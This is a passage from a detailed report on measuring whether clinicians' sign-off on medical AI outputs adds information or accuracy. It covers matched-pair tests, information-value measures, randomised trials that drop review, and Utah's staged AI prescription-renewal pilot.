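2. Count the mistakes in the clinicians' real decisions about these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone.
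4. Count the mistakes in the swapped data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate how often the swapped data fit the outcomes at least as well as the real decisions did. A coin toss settles ties.

Suppose an algorithm has identical inputs for two patients, and the doctor admits the first and sends the second home. The first then needs emergency treatment and the second recovers, so both decisions were right and swapping them would make both wrong. A doctor who had no information beyond the algorithm's inputs would have been just as likely to make the opposite choices. Over many pairs, swapping that doctor's decisions would remove mistakes about as often as it added them.

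The null hypothesis is that the outcome Y is independent of the clinician's decision Ŷ, given the algorithm's inputs X (Y ⊥ Ŷ | X). The p-value is the share calculated in step 5, and it estimates how often the decisions of clinicians with no extra information would fit the outcomes this well by luck. A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the clinicians know nothing extra, and a high p-value may only mean that there were too few pairs.

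When decisions and outcomes are each either yes or no, a pair affects the result only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. Swapping those decisions either creates one missed case and one needless treatment or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a missed case is than a needless treatment.

In simulations with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the first expert's extra information 94% of the time. When Alur and colleagues added U to the inputs, which left the expert with no extra information, the test gave a false positive 3% of the time.

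### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for findings such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin to give a risk score from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

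Admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a given score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it sends home.

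| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold, a score of 7, is right for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, but it misses far more patients in danger. Per 1,000 patients, the doctors would miss about 4 bad outcomes and admit about 440 people needlessly, while the threshold would miss about 113 and admit about 93 needlessly. The doctors' decisions are therefore better if a missed case is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission, which it surely is when the patient might bleed to death. At the threshold the guidelines suggest, the score is only five percentage points more accurate than the doctors.

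ExpertTest avoids this argument about thresholds. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have worsened the fit in 42 pairs and improved it in 2. If each of those 44 pairs had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion times. The doctors' decisions must have been based on, or correlated with, something outside the score's nine inputs. One candidate is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out and the hospital's records may not contain.

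The evidence that the doctors' decisions carry information the AI lacks is very strong, but the effect is modest. Swapping decisions at random within the pairs would have added about 40 mistakes among 2,000 patients, raising the error rate by about 2 percentage points. Most pairs provide no evidence either way, because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

The test also can't show that the information came from a doctor's judgement. If one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and admitted more people, pairing patients from different hospitals could produce the same pattern without any doctor noticing anything. Pairing patients within the same hospital and shift would reduce that risk.

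### Testing a signed decision

An evaluator can adapt the test to sign-off by pairing cases that have the same AI output and swapping the signed decisions within each pair. Alur and colleagues ran a version of this, pairing patients by the score itself instead of its nine inputs. In 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps worsened the fit and 3 improved it.

Pairing on the inputs tests whether clinicians have information that no algorithm could extract from the same data. Pairing on the AI's output instead tests only whether clinicians add information to that output, and a better model might extract the same information from the record. This second test is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to keep its current sign-off.

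The test still works in sign-off, where the clinician has already seen the AI's output, because both cases in a pair have the same output. If clinicians approve everything, no pair contains two different decisions, and the test shows no added information. Drafted text is harder to test because two drafts are rarely alike. An evaluator could reduce each reply to one decision, such as whether it tells the patient to be seen that day, and pair patient messages that received the same advice and a similar urgency rating from the AI.

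Clinicians' decisions can pass this test even when their review makes the results worse. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans as showing disease, all with the same confidence, and 900 of the flags are right. Radiologists override 30 of the 100 wrong flags and 90 of the 900 right ones. Their overrides carry information, because they are three times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one. Among 500 random pairs of scans, swapping the two decisions would worsen the fit in about 24 pairs and improve it in about 6, a split that chance alone would produce less than once in 500 times. But review corrected 30 outputs and made 90 others wrong, for a net increase of 60 errors.

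Among cases with the same AI output, overrides carry useful information whenever the catch rate is higher than the damage rate. The break-even rule from the net-value formula sets a higher bar for improving accuracy: the catch rate must be more than nine times the damage rate when 10% of outputs are wrong, and more than 49 times when 2% are wrong.

Review can also improve accuracy without adding any information the AI lacks. If most of an AI's alerts are wrong, a doctor who overrides all of them without looking will be right more often than the AI. This could partly explain why doctors seemed to outperform the high-dose alerts described earlier. A better alert threshold would help a hospital with alerts like these more than a reviewer would.

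### What the information is worth

A p-value gives no idea of how useful the clinician's information is. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible conclusion from whatever information is available:

value of clinician's information = R(AI output and clinician's decision) − R(AI output alone)

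R is the average payoff that the ideal decision-maker would achieve. To estimate it, an evaluator fits one model that predicts the true answer from the AI's output, and another that also uses the clinician's decision. On cases not used to fit the models, the evaluator then chooses the best action under each model and compares the payoffs.

In the scan example, 90 of the 120 overridden flags were right. An ideal decision-maker would keep those flags unless a false flag was more than three times as harmful as a miss. If the two errors are equally harmful, the radiologists' overrides add no value for this decision, however small the p-value. If the hospital has a third option, such as a second reading, the overrides are a good guide to which scans need it, because overridden flags are wrong 25% of the time and approved ones 8% of the time.

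*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to chest X-rays. It compared radiologists' written reports with predictions from five AI models, using blood tests for heart problems as the reference standard. For every model, the reports and the predictions each contained information the other lacked. The payoff used in the analysis rewarded accurate probabilities, so even a small shift in the estimated risk had some value. A hospital that has to choose between two treatments might get less value from the same reports.

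The measure can also show whether people fail to use information the AI gives them. In a study of fake videos that Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available from all sources together. People's judgements contained about 15% before they saw the AI's predictions and only about 30% after they saw them and could revise their answers, so over half of the value in the AI's predictions was lost. The participants were online volunteers, but a hospital could make the same calculation for AI drafts and signed decisions. If the signed decisions contain less information than the drafts, reviewers are discarding some of what the AI got right.

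A more familiar version of this method compares a risk model's performance with and without the clinician's opinion. Researchers often measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, a model that combined a surgical risk score with clinicians' estimates reached an AUROC of 0.92. It performed better than the score alone (p = 0.021) or the clinicians' estimates alone (p < 0.001).

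### Finding the cases where a clinician helps

A hospital could save a lot of time if it knew which patients benefit from review. One way to find out is to compare patients with identical inputs, but few patients match exactly. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the data on the bleeding patients and found 669 different combinations of the nine inputs among 2,893 people. Most combinations had only a handful of patients, too few to show whether doctors helped.

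Their solution, the indistinguishability framework, puts patients in the same group if no algorithm of a chosen kind can tell which of them will have the outcome. Formally, a group S is α-indistinguishable if every algorithm f of that kind satisfies:

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

The covariance measures how closely the algorithm's predictions follow the outcomes within the group, and α is a small tolerance. If the doctors' decisions follow the outcomes within that group, they contain information that these algorithms can't provide. The more closely they follow the outcomes, the more a prediction that uses the doctors' decisions improves on the best of these algorithms.

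For the bleeding patients, the chosen algorithms were decision trees with up to three levels of questions, which could include questions about the score itself. The trees reduced the 669 combinations to seven groups. Doctors' decisions remained linked to outcomes within these groups, but using the decisions in every group did not significantly improve predictions for 724 other patients. The mean squared error was 0.136 with the decisions and 0.144 without them.

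A hospital can instead choose a rule for each group: admit everyone, send everyone home or ask a doctor. With seven groups, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy consulted doctors about just one group and made 86% of decisions automatically. It caught 97.4% of bad outcomes and admitted 53.6% of the patients who could have gone home, while doctors caught 99.7% and admitted 77.0%. Per 1,000 patients, the policy had about 136 fewer needless admissions but 10 more missed cases. According to the paper, it may be unsuitable for real use because guidelines recommend a sensitivity of at least 99%. The figures are also probably optimistic, because the same 724 patients were used to compare the policies and to report their performance.

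Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the framework to 500 chest X-rays, looking for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists were no better overall than eight leading algorithms from a public competition. But in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and the radiologists could partly tell which of these reports were wrong. The published percentages correspond to 106 X-rays with a collapse and 42 without:

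| | False positives corrected (of 42) | Real cases wrongly cleared (of 106) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

The paper reports that, on its measure, the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these X-rays. That measure is a correlation, which is zero for any algorithm that gives every patient the same answer. But replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would have removed one error for each of two radiologists and added nine for the third. It would also have replaced false alarms with missed cases, which are often worse. As in the scan example, these real radiologists' answers contain information, but simply letting them overrule the AI barely helps.

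The radiologists had only the X-ray, so they must have seen something in the image that the algorithms didn't detect. They might have added more if they had also had the patient's history. However, the reference standard was the majority view of five other radiologists, which may favour readers with the same training.

### When the decision changes the outcome

All these methods assume that the clinician's decision doesn't affect the outcome. But successful treatment can make a clinician's correct decision look like a mistake, just as it can make a correct alert look false. The test can then fail to detect information that the clinician had and the AI lacked.

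The bleeding study could have the opposite error, making the doctors look better informed than they were. One of its outcomes was an urgent procedure in hospital, which patients sent home could have only if they came back. A patient who would have had the procedure if admitted might recover at home and count as a correct discharge. Patients who returned to a different hospital system also counted as correct discharges. The study's design reduced the first problem, because a specialist usually decided on the procedure rather than the emergency doctor, but couldn't rule it out.

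The test therefore suits diagnosis better than treatment, because signing a report doesn't change whether the patient had the disease when scanned. Selective labels are still a problem if only some patients get the diagnostic test that confirms or rules out the disease.

### When good matches run out

The more detailed the data, the fewer cases match closely. One simulation in *Auditing for Human Expertise* used 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert who had no extra information. When the test used all 250 possible pairs, many of them poor matches, it wrongly indicated extra information every time. An evaluator should keep only the closest pairs and check that the result doesn't depend on how many are kept.

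Other tests avoid swapping pairs but need different assumptions. The test in *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) is certain to detect a real link in a large enough sample if the evaluator knows one of the underlying distributions, such as how often clinicians would make each decision for each kind of patient. A hospital would have to estimate this distribution, and a poor estimate could give a misleading result.

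Strict matching also leaves fewer pairs that count, meaning pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ. In another simulation, a test on 150 such pairs had about an 80% chance of detecting clinicians who got 60% of them the right way round. Only 44 of 1,000 pairs in the bleeding study were of this kind. At that rate, a hospital would need about 3,400 pairs, or 6,800 patients, to get 150.

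An experiment can avoid matching by controlling what clinicians know. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the Collab-CXR data, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays in one part of the study, 15 in each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw the patient's history. Comparing readings with and without the history measures how much it helps.

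### When the AI's inputs come from the clinician

An AI system's output can also reflect what the clinician already suspected, as happened when sepsis alerts came after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Pairing patients on the AI's inputs then matches people the doctor was already worried about, and the test counts the doctor's suspicion as information from the AI.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) showed how much clinicians' orders can reveal about a patient's risk. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data and records of clinicians' orders. With charges from the first day, the models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records.

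*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an early version of Epic's sepsis model that had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47 when the evaluation included only predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. An updated version lost only about 0.02 in a similar check, so the size of the drop varies between models. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a model on information from before a chosen sign that clinicians had recognised the problem, such as the first relevant order, and repeating the analysis with other signs. ExpertTest needs the same precaution because it may otherwise understate what clinicians know.

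### Having information and using it well

Even clinicians with valuable information can combine it badly with the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked that the AI's evidence partly duplicated their own.

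The second mistake is called correlation neglect. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, and a blood test raises it to 50%. The doctor and the AI both use the test result, and both estimate 50%. A doctor who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence will count the blood test twice and conclude that the probability is 90%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. If people and AI share much of their evidence, the penalty can exceed the value. The roles are reversed when a clinician signs off on AI output, but the same reasoning applies. Sign-off adds value only if the benefit of the clinician's extra information exceeds the harm from mistakes in using it.

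If ExpertTest shows that clinicians' decisions carry information the AI lacks, but a paired comparison shows that their review adds errors, sign-off is a poor way to use what they know. The hospital could instead record their opinion before they see the AI's, or treat an override as a request for a second reading rather than a final decision. If a large, well-matched test finds no extra information, more training in how to weigh the AI's advice is unlikely to help. The clinicians would need a new source of information, such as a call to the patient or time at the bedside.

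## Randomising review and reducing it in stages

With override logs and matched pairs, a hospital can only estimate what would have happened without the clinician. It can observe this directly by letting a random sample of AI outputs take effect unreviewed.

A paired comparison shows whether clinicians' edits improve a draft, without any patient having to receive an unchecked one. But it can't show what happens after a wrong draft goes out. A pharmacist may stop a wrong dose, the patient may phone to query it, or nobody may notice. A randomised trial measures those consequences and the time clinicians save by not reviewing.

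### How to run the trial

1. Choose a kind of output whose errors rarely do much harm, such as replies about appointments.
2. Randomly assign each output to full review, sampled review or no prior review. In the sampled arm, a clinician checks perhaps one output in ten before it takes effect.
3. Save every AI draft and the version that took effect.
4. Have independent raters judge outputs from all three arms without knowing which arm they came from, and record later events such as return visits and corrected prescriptions.
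5. Compare the arms as assigned, even if a clinician opened some outputs that were meant to go unread.

The usual aim is to show non-inferiority, meaning that dropping review doesn't raise the error rate by more than a margin the hospital fixes in advance. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong with full review, and the hospital would accept up to 3% without it. If review makes no difference, the trial needs about 3,100 outputs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is within the margin. If only serious errors are counted, which occur in 0.2% of outputs, and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the trial needs about 31,000 per arm.

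Sampled review can directly fix only a small share of errors. Its main use is to warn the hospital when the AI gets worse, so the trial should also record how long a new fault goes unnoticed in each arm.

### Ethical conditions and stopping rules

Randomising review is ethical only if there is real doubt about whether review helps. The hospital should first run a paired comparison and a test with planted errors, and go ahead with the trial only if the effect of review looks small or uncertain. Review can also add errors, so keeping it isn't automatically the cautious choice.

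Patients should know about the trial and be able to ask for a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a useful model. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, and under the agreement patients must consent and can request a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician. The system must also pass complex cases to a physician automatically.

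A committee with no stake in the result should be able to stop the trial under a rule written in advance. For example, it might stop the no-review arm if raters find three serious errors in the first 500 outputs. An AI with a true serious error rate of 2% would almost certainly trigger that rule, while one with a rate of 0.2% would trigger it about 8% of the time.

The rule protects patients only if raters check the unreviewed outputs quickly, ideally within a day. They will then find some errors in time to correct them, and they should. Each corrected error still has to count as an error. The corrections also mean that patients in this arm will do somewhat better than they would if nobody checked the outputs.

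### Legal obstacles

In many places a hospital can't legally run the no-review arm. Renewing a prescription normally requires a licence, which software doesn't have. Utah's licensing division agreed not to take enforcement action over Doctronic's AI renewals, or against the physicians named as prescribers, as long as the company keeps to the contract. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state is making similar agreements for some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy programme.

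The Utah waiver is narrow, since patients can still sue and federal law still applies. Software would also have trouble meeting FDA's fourth criterion for staying outside device regulation if no clinician reviewed its recommendations. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

Liability needs to be settled before the first unreviewed output goes out. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, four months after the launch, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

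The state also told its own medical regulators late. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked for the programme to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a "controlled test" and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Both points were fair, but a hospital planning a trial would do better to have this argument before the trial starts.

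### A trial that removed the clinician

No published trial appears to have randomised drafted messages or notes to sign-off or no sign-off. The closest clinical trial was a Montreal trial of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI can predict from the camera image whether a tiny polyp is an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024) randomly assigned 467 patients to receive either the AI's diagnosis alone or the diagnosis of an endoscopist who had seen the AI's. The trial used pathology results as the reference standard for the optical diagnoses in both arms.

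The AI alone was right for 77.2% of polyps, and endoscopists with the AI were right for 72.1%. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points in the endoscopists' favour to 14 points in the AI's. The time the AI alone set until the patient's next colonoscopy matched the pathology-based interval in 91.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for endoscopists with the AI (p = 0.016).

The endoscopists may have had a harder task than the AI, so this result may not show that review did harm. In *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, Rex argues that the AI's apparent advantage on intervals came from letting endoscopists predict an additional type of polyp, the sessile serrated lesion. Neither people nor current AI can reliably tell a tiny sessile serrated lesion from a harmless polyp.

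Other figures from the trial support Rex. *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract, gives each arm's sensitivity and specificity for adenomas. Together with the predictive values, these imply that both arms were right about 80% of the time when judged only on whether a polyp was an adenoma. The AI alone correctly identified slightly more of the adenomas and gave more false positives, though neither difference was significant. So the endoscopists probably changed the mix of errors more than the number.

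Equal performance doesn't make either option safe. The 2026 review *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that matching a comparator of modest accuracy does not guarantee meeting professional thresholds for optical diagnosis. A hospital should therefore set a maximum error rate as well as a non-inferiority margin.

### Screening trials that reduced human reading

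Trials in breast screening are much larger, but they removed only part of the human reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI arm, one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

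The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram that found nothing. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so its upper end was just below the trial's limit of a 20% increase. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the standard arm, without causing more false alarms.

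This is strong evidence for the changes as a whole, but it doesn't show that the second radiologist added nothing. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, and that help could have made up for any loss from reading fewer mammograms twice. A trial of dropping review should keep everything else the same in both arms.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial, went further by testing a strategy in which radiologists did not read low-risk mammograms. The trial applied both this strategy and the standard one to all 31,301 women, so two radiologists still read every mammogram.

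The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. Leaving some mammograms unread by radiologists can't find extra cancers, so the gain presumably came from the AI support they had when reading the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy also called back 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. That increase failed the trial's non-inferiority test.

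Running both strategies in parallel is a good first step for any hospital that wants to stop reviewing low-risk outputs. It saves no time during the test, but the hospital learns which errors it would have let through, without exposing any patient to them.

### Hiding the advice instead of removing the clinician

Where the law requires a human decision, an evaluator can randomise whether the human sees the AI's output. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with judges in the bail study described earlier, and recorded the algorithm's recommendation in every case, whether or not the judge saw it. They could then compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone, although the algorithm never decided a case.

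The judge either released a defendant without payment or required cash bail. An error meant releasing somebody who then committed misconduct, or requiring bail from somebody who would have behaved. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but the error rate in each arm can be written as:

error rate = P(released, misconduct) − P(released, no misconduct) + P(would behave if released)

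The first two terms are in the court records. The last is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms on average, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one arm's error rate from the other's. The difference gives the effect of showing the judge the recommendation.

The algorithm alone is harder to assess. In the arm where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 232 of 948 cases. In 162 of these, the algorithm recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, so the defendant's later behaviour showed which was right. In the other 70, the judge required bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had followed it. The researchers calculated the algorithm's best and worst possible results given those missing outcomes.

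Suppose doctors see an AI's recommendations for 1,000 emergency patients. They send home 60 patients whom the AI recommended admitting, and 6 of those 60 come back seriously ill. They admit 30 whom the AI recommended sending home.

For the 60 patients, the AI was right about 6 and the doctors about 54, so the AI alone would have made 48 more errors. If all 30 admitted patients would have been fine at home, the AI alone would have made 30 fewer errors among them, or 18 more overall. If all 30 would have become seriously ill, it would have made 78 more overall. Review therefore prevented between 18 and 78 errors. If the doctors had admitted 60 patients against the AI's advice, the range would run from 12 errors added to 108 prevented, and the evaluator could not tell whether review helped.

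The method needs three assumptions:

- Chance decides who sees the advice, or at least nothing unrecorded affects both that and the outcome.
- Every kind of case can end up in either arm.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the decision. A doctor who tells a patient "the computer thinks you're high-risk" may break this assumption, because the patient may then behave differently.

In the bail study, showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. It tended to recommend requiring bail from people who would have behaved. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

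These results come from one county and don't predict how a doctor would compare with a medical AI. But the design would suit a hospital's alerts and treatment recommendations, since a clinician makes every decision. It offers little for drafted text, where a paired comparison already shows both versions.

### Why a short trial can mislead

Reviewers change with practice, and may learn where the AI goes wrong or come to trust it and stop reading its outputs. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

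Wang and Baiocchi define four effects of giving people an algorithm's help. The same definitions work if the thing a hospital switches on or off is review. Suppose a hospital follows four groups of clinicians and measures wrong outputs in the sixth month:

| Group | Reviewed in months 1–5 | Reviews in month 6 | Wrong outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reviewed | No | No | 20 |
| New reviewers | No | Yes | 12 |
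| Long-term reviewers | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Former reviewers | Yes | No | 20 |

The immediate effect, which compares new reviewers with clinicians who never reviewed, is 8 fewer errors here. The habituation effect, which compares long-term reviewers with new ones, is 4 more errors. The global effect compares long-term reviewers with clinicians who never reviewed, and is the sum of the two, 4 fewer errors. A two-week trial would have measured roughly the immediate effect and made review look twice as useful as it is in the long run.

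The skilling effect is the difference between former reviewers and clinicians who never reviewed. It shows what remains after people lose the algorithm's help, so it can reveal deskilling. The effect is zero in the table because, once review stops, the finished draft takes effect unchanged and the clinician's past experience can't alter it. It would be more useful for a hospital to know whether clinicians who have stopped reviewing can start again if the AI gets worse. To find out, the hospital could add a group that stops for three months and then resumes.

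Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to separate these effects. Some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, some start on staggered dates, and others stop on staggered dates. A hospital testing review would stagger when clinicians start and stop reviewing. If long-term reviewers miss more errors in June than new reviewers do, the cause is probably habituation rather than a June software update that affected everyone.

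The design also largely avoids two problems with randomising individual outputs, because it assigns whole clinicians or clinics. A clinician who reviews only a third of the usual drafts has more time for each, so the full-review arm gets better review than it would in practice. The clinician's experience with the reviewed drafts may also affect how they handle the rest.

But splitting the reviewers into many small groups makes each estimate less precise. If a hospital with 20 reviewers only wants to know whether to keep review, it would do better to assign them to two groups, run the trial for six months and give most weight to the later months.

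### Utah's staged reduction

Utah has chosen to reduce review in stages rather than randomise it. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The contract sets out three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
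3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the data sheet Utah published on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the other 31% were overcautious.

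Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They have an interest in the AI doing well, although the state has since begun an independent review. A second physician looked at the renewals that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of cases.

The 97% is generous, because only the renewals that the first physician questioned got a second opinion, which could raise agreement but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 91% that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

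Suppose the AI recommends approving 720 of 1,000 renewal requests. At these rates, the first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would find about 43 of those acceptable. If the second physician was right, review would delay about two sound renewals for each one that stayed in doubt. That could still be worthwhile, since a short delay usually does less harm than a dangerous renewal.

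None of these figures measures accuracy, because the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first and judged it from the information the AI had gathered. That information includes a pharmacy dispensing record but not necessarily the patient's medical record. The state's May memorandum lists what a dispensing record can leave out, such as recent blood tests, new kidney disease and a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these things, the AI and the physician can agree on a wrong renewal.

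*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the AI decides much as a typical reviewer does, though two physicians missing the same information will also agree. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either. The state could learn more by giving the reviewing physician the full record for a random half of the patients who share it. If physicians with the full record reject many more renewals than those without it, the 91% figure made the AI look better than it is.

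The pilot also has no comparison group. If problems become more common in the second stage, the cause could be the loss of prior review, a different mix of patients or a change to the software. The contract names benchmarks, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks for them. It defines each stage by a number of patients rather than by a result, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

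The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so the published results can't show how unreviewed renewals turn out. The state said after about three months, on its page about the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

### How much a clean record proves

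Suppose physicians check the AI's outputs for the first 250 patients and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of 250 clean cases is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so a rate of up to about 1.2% is still plausible. In general, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate after n clean cases is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

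The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a third, as the physicians did in the test with 18 patient messages, the limit is three times as high:

| Cases without a known serious error | Upper limit if reviewers catch all errors | Upper limit if they catch one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
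| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 0.7% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 12 serious errors per 1,000 patients, which few hospitals would accept for routine renewals. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, even with reviewers who catch every error.

The limit is also an average across all drugs. With about 190 drugs and 250 patients, most drugs will come up only once or twice in the first stage, if at all. The contract specifies 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics (2026) described the plan as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test.

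The choice of drugs therefore matters as much as the number of patients. The original list included flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that the state has since decided to remove. It also included blood thinners, for which the memorandum now proposes screening questions. If a patient reports unusual bleeding, for example, the request must go to a physician.

Later sampling has the same weakness. If physicians check 50 renewals a month and an update raises the serious error rate to 2%, the first month's sample has only a 64% chance of containing a serious error, and the physicians still have to notice it. Checking more cases in the weeks after an update would catch such a change sooner than spreading the same effort evenly over the year.

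### Deciding what to do with review

A hospital deciding whether to keep, target, sample or end review should first divide its AI outputs into risk groups, using only information available before a clinician sees them. It can then estimate the net value of review in each group, with a 95% interval. The table applies only if the hospital has also set a maximum acceptable rate of serious errors.

| Result | Decision |
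|---|---|
| Net value is clearly positive in every group | Keep full review |
| Net value is clearly positive in some groups only | Target review at those groups |
| Unclear, and errors could be serious | Keep full review and collect more data |
| Unclear, and errors are minor | Review a sample |
| Clearly negative, and the upper limit on serious errors is acceptable | End prior review and audit outputs afterwards |
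| Clearly negative, but serious errors may be too common | Stop using the AI for these outputs, or find a better check |

In the last case, review does harm and the AI alone may not be safe either, so neither keeping review nor dropping it solves the problem.

Managers will also want to know how much reviewer time it takes to remove one error:

minutes per error fixed = minutes per output / (e·c − (1 − e)·k)

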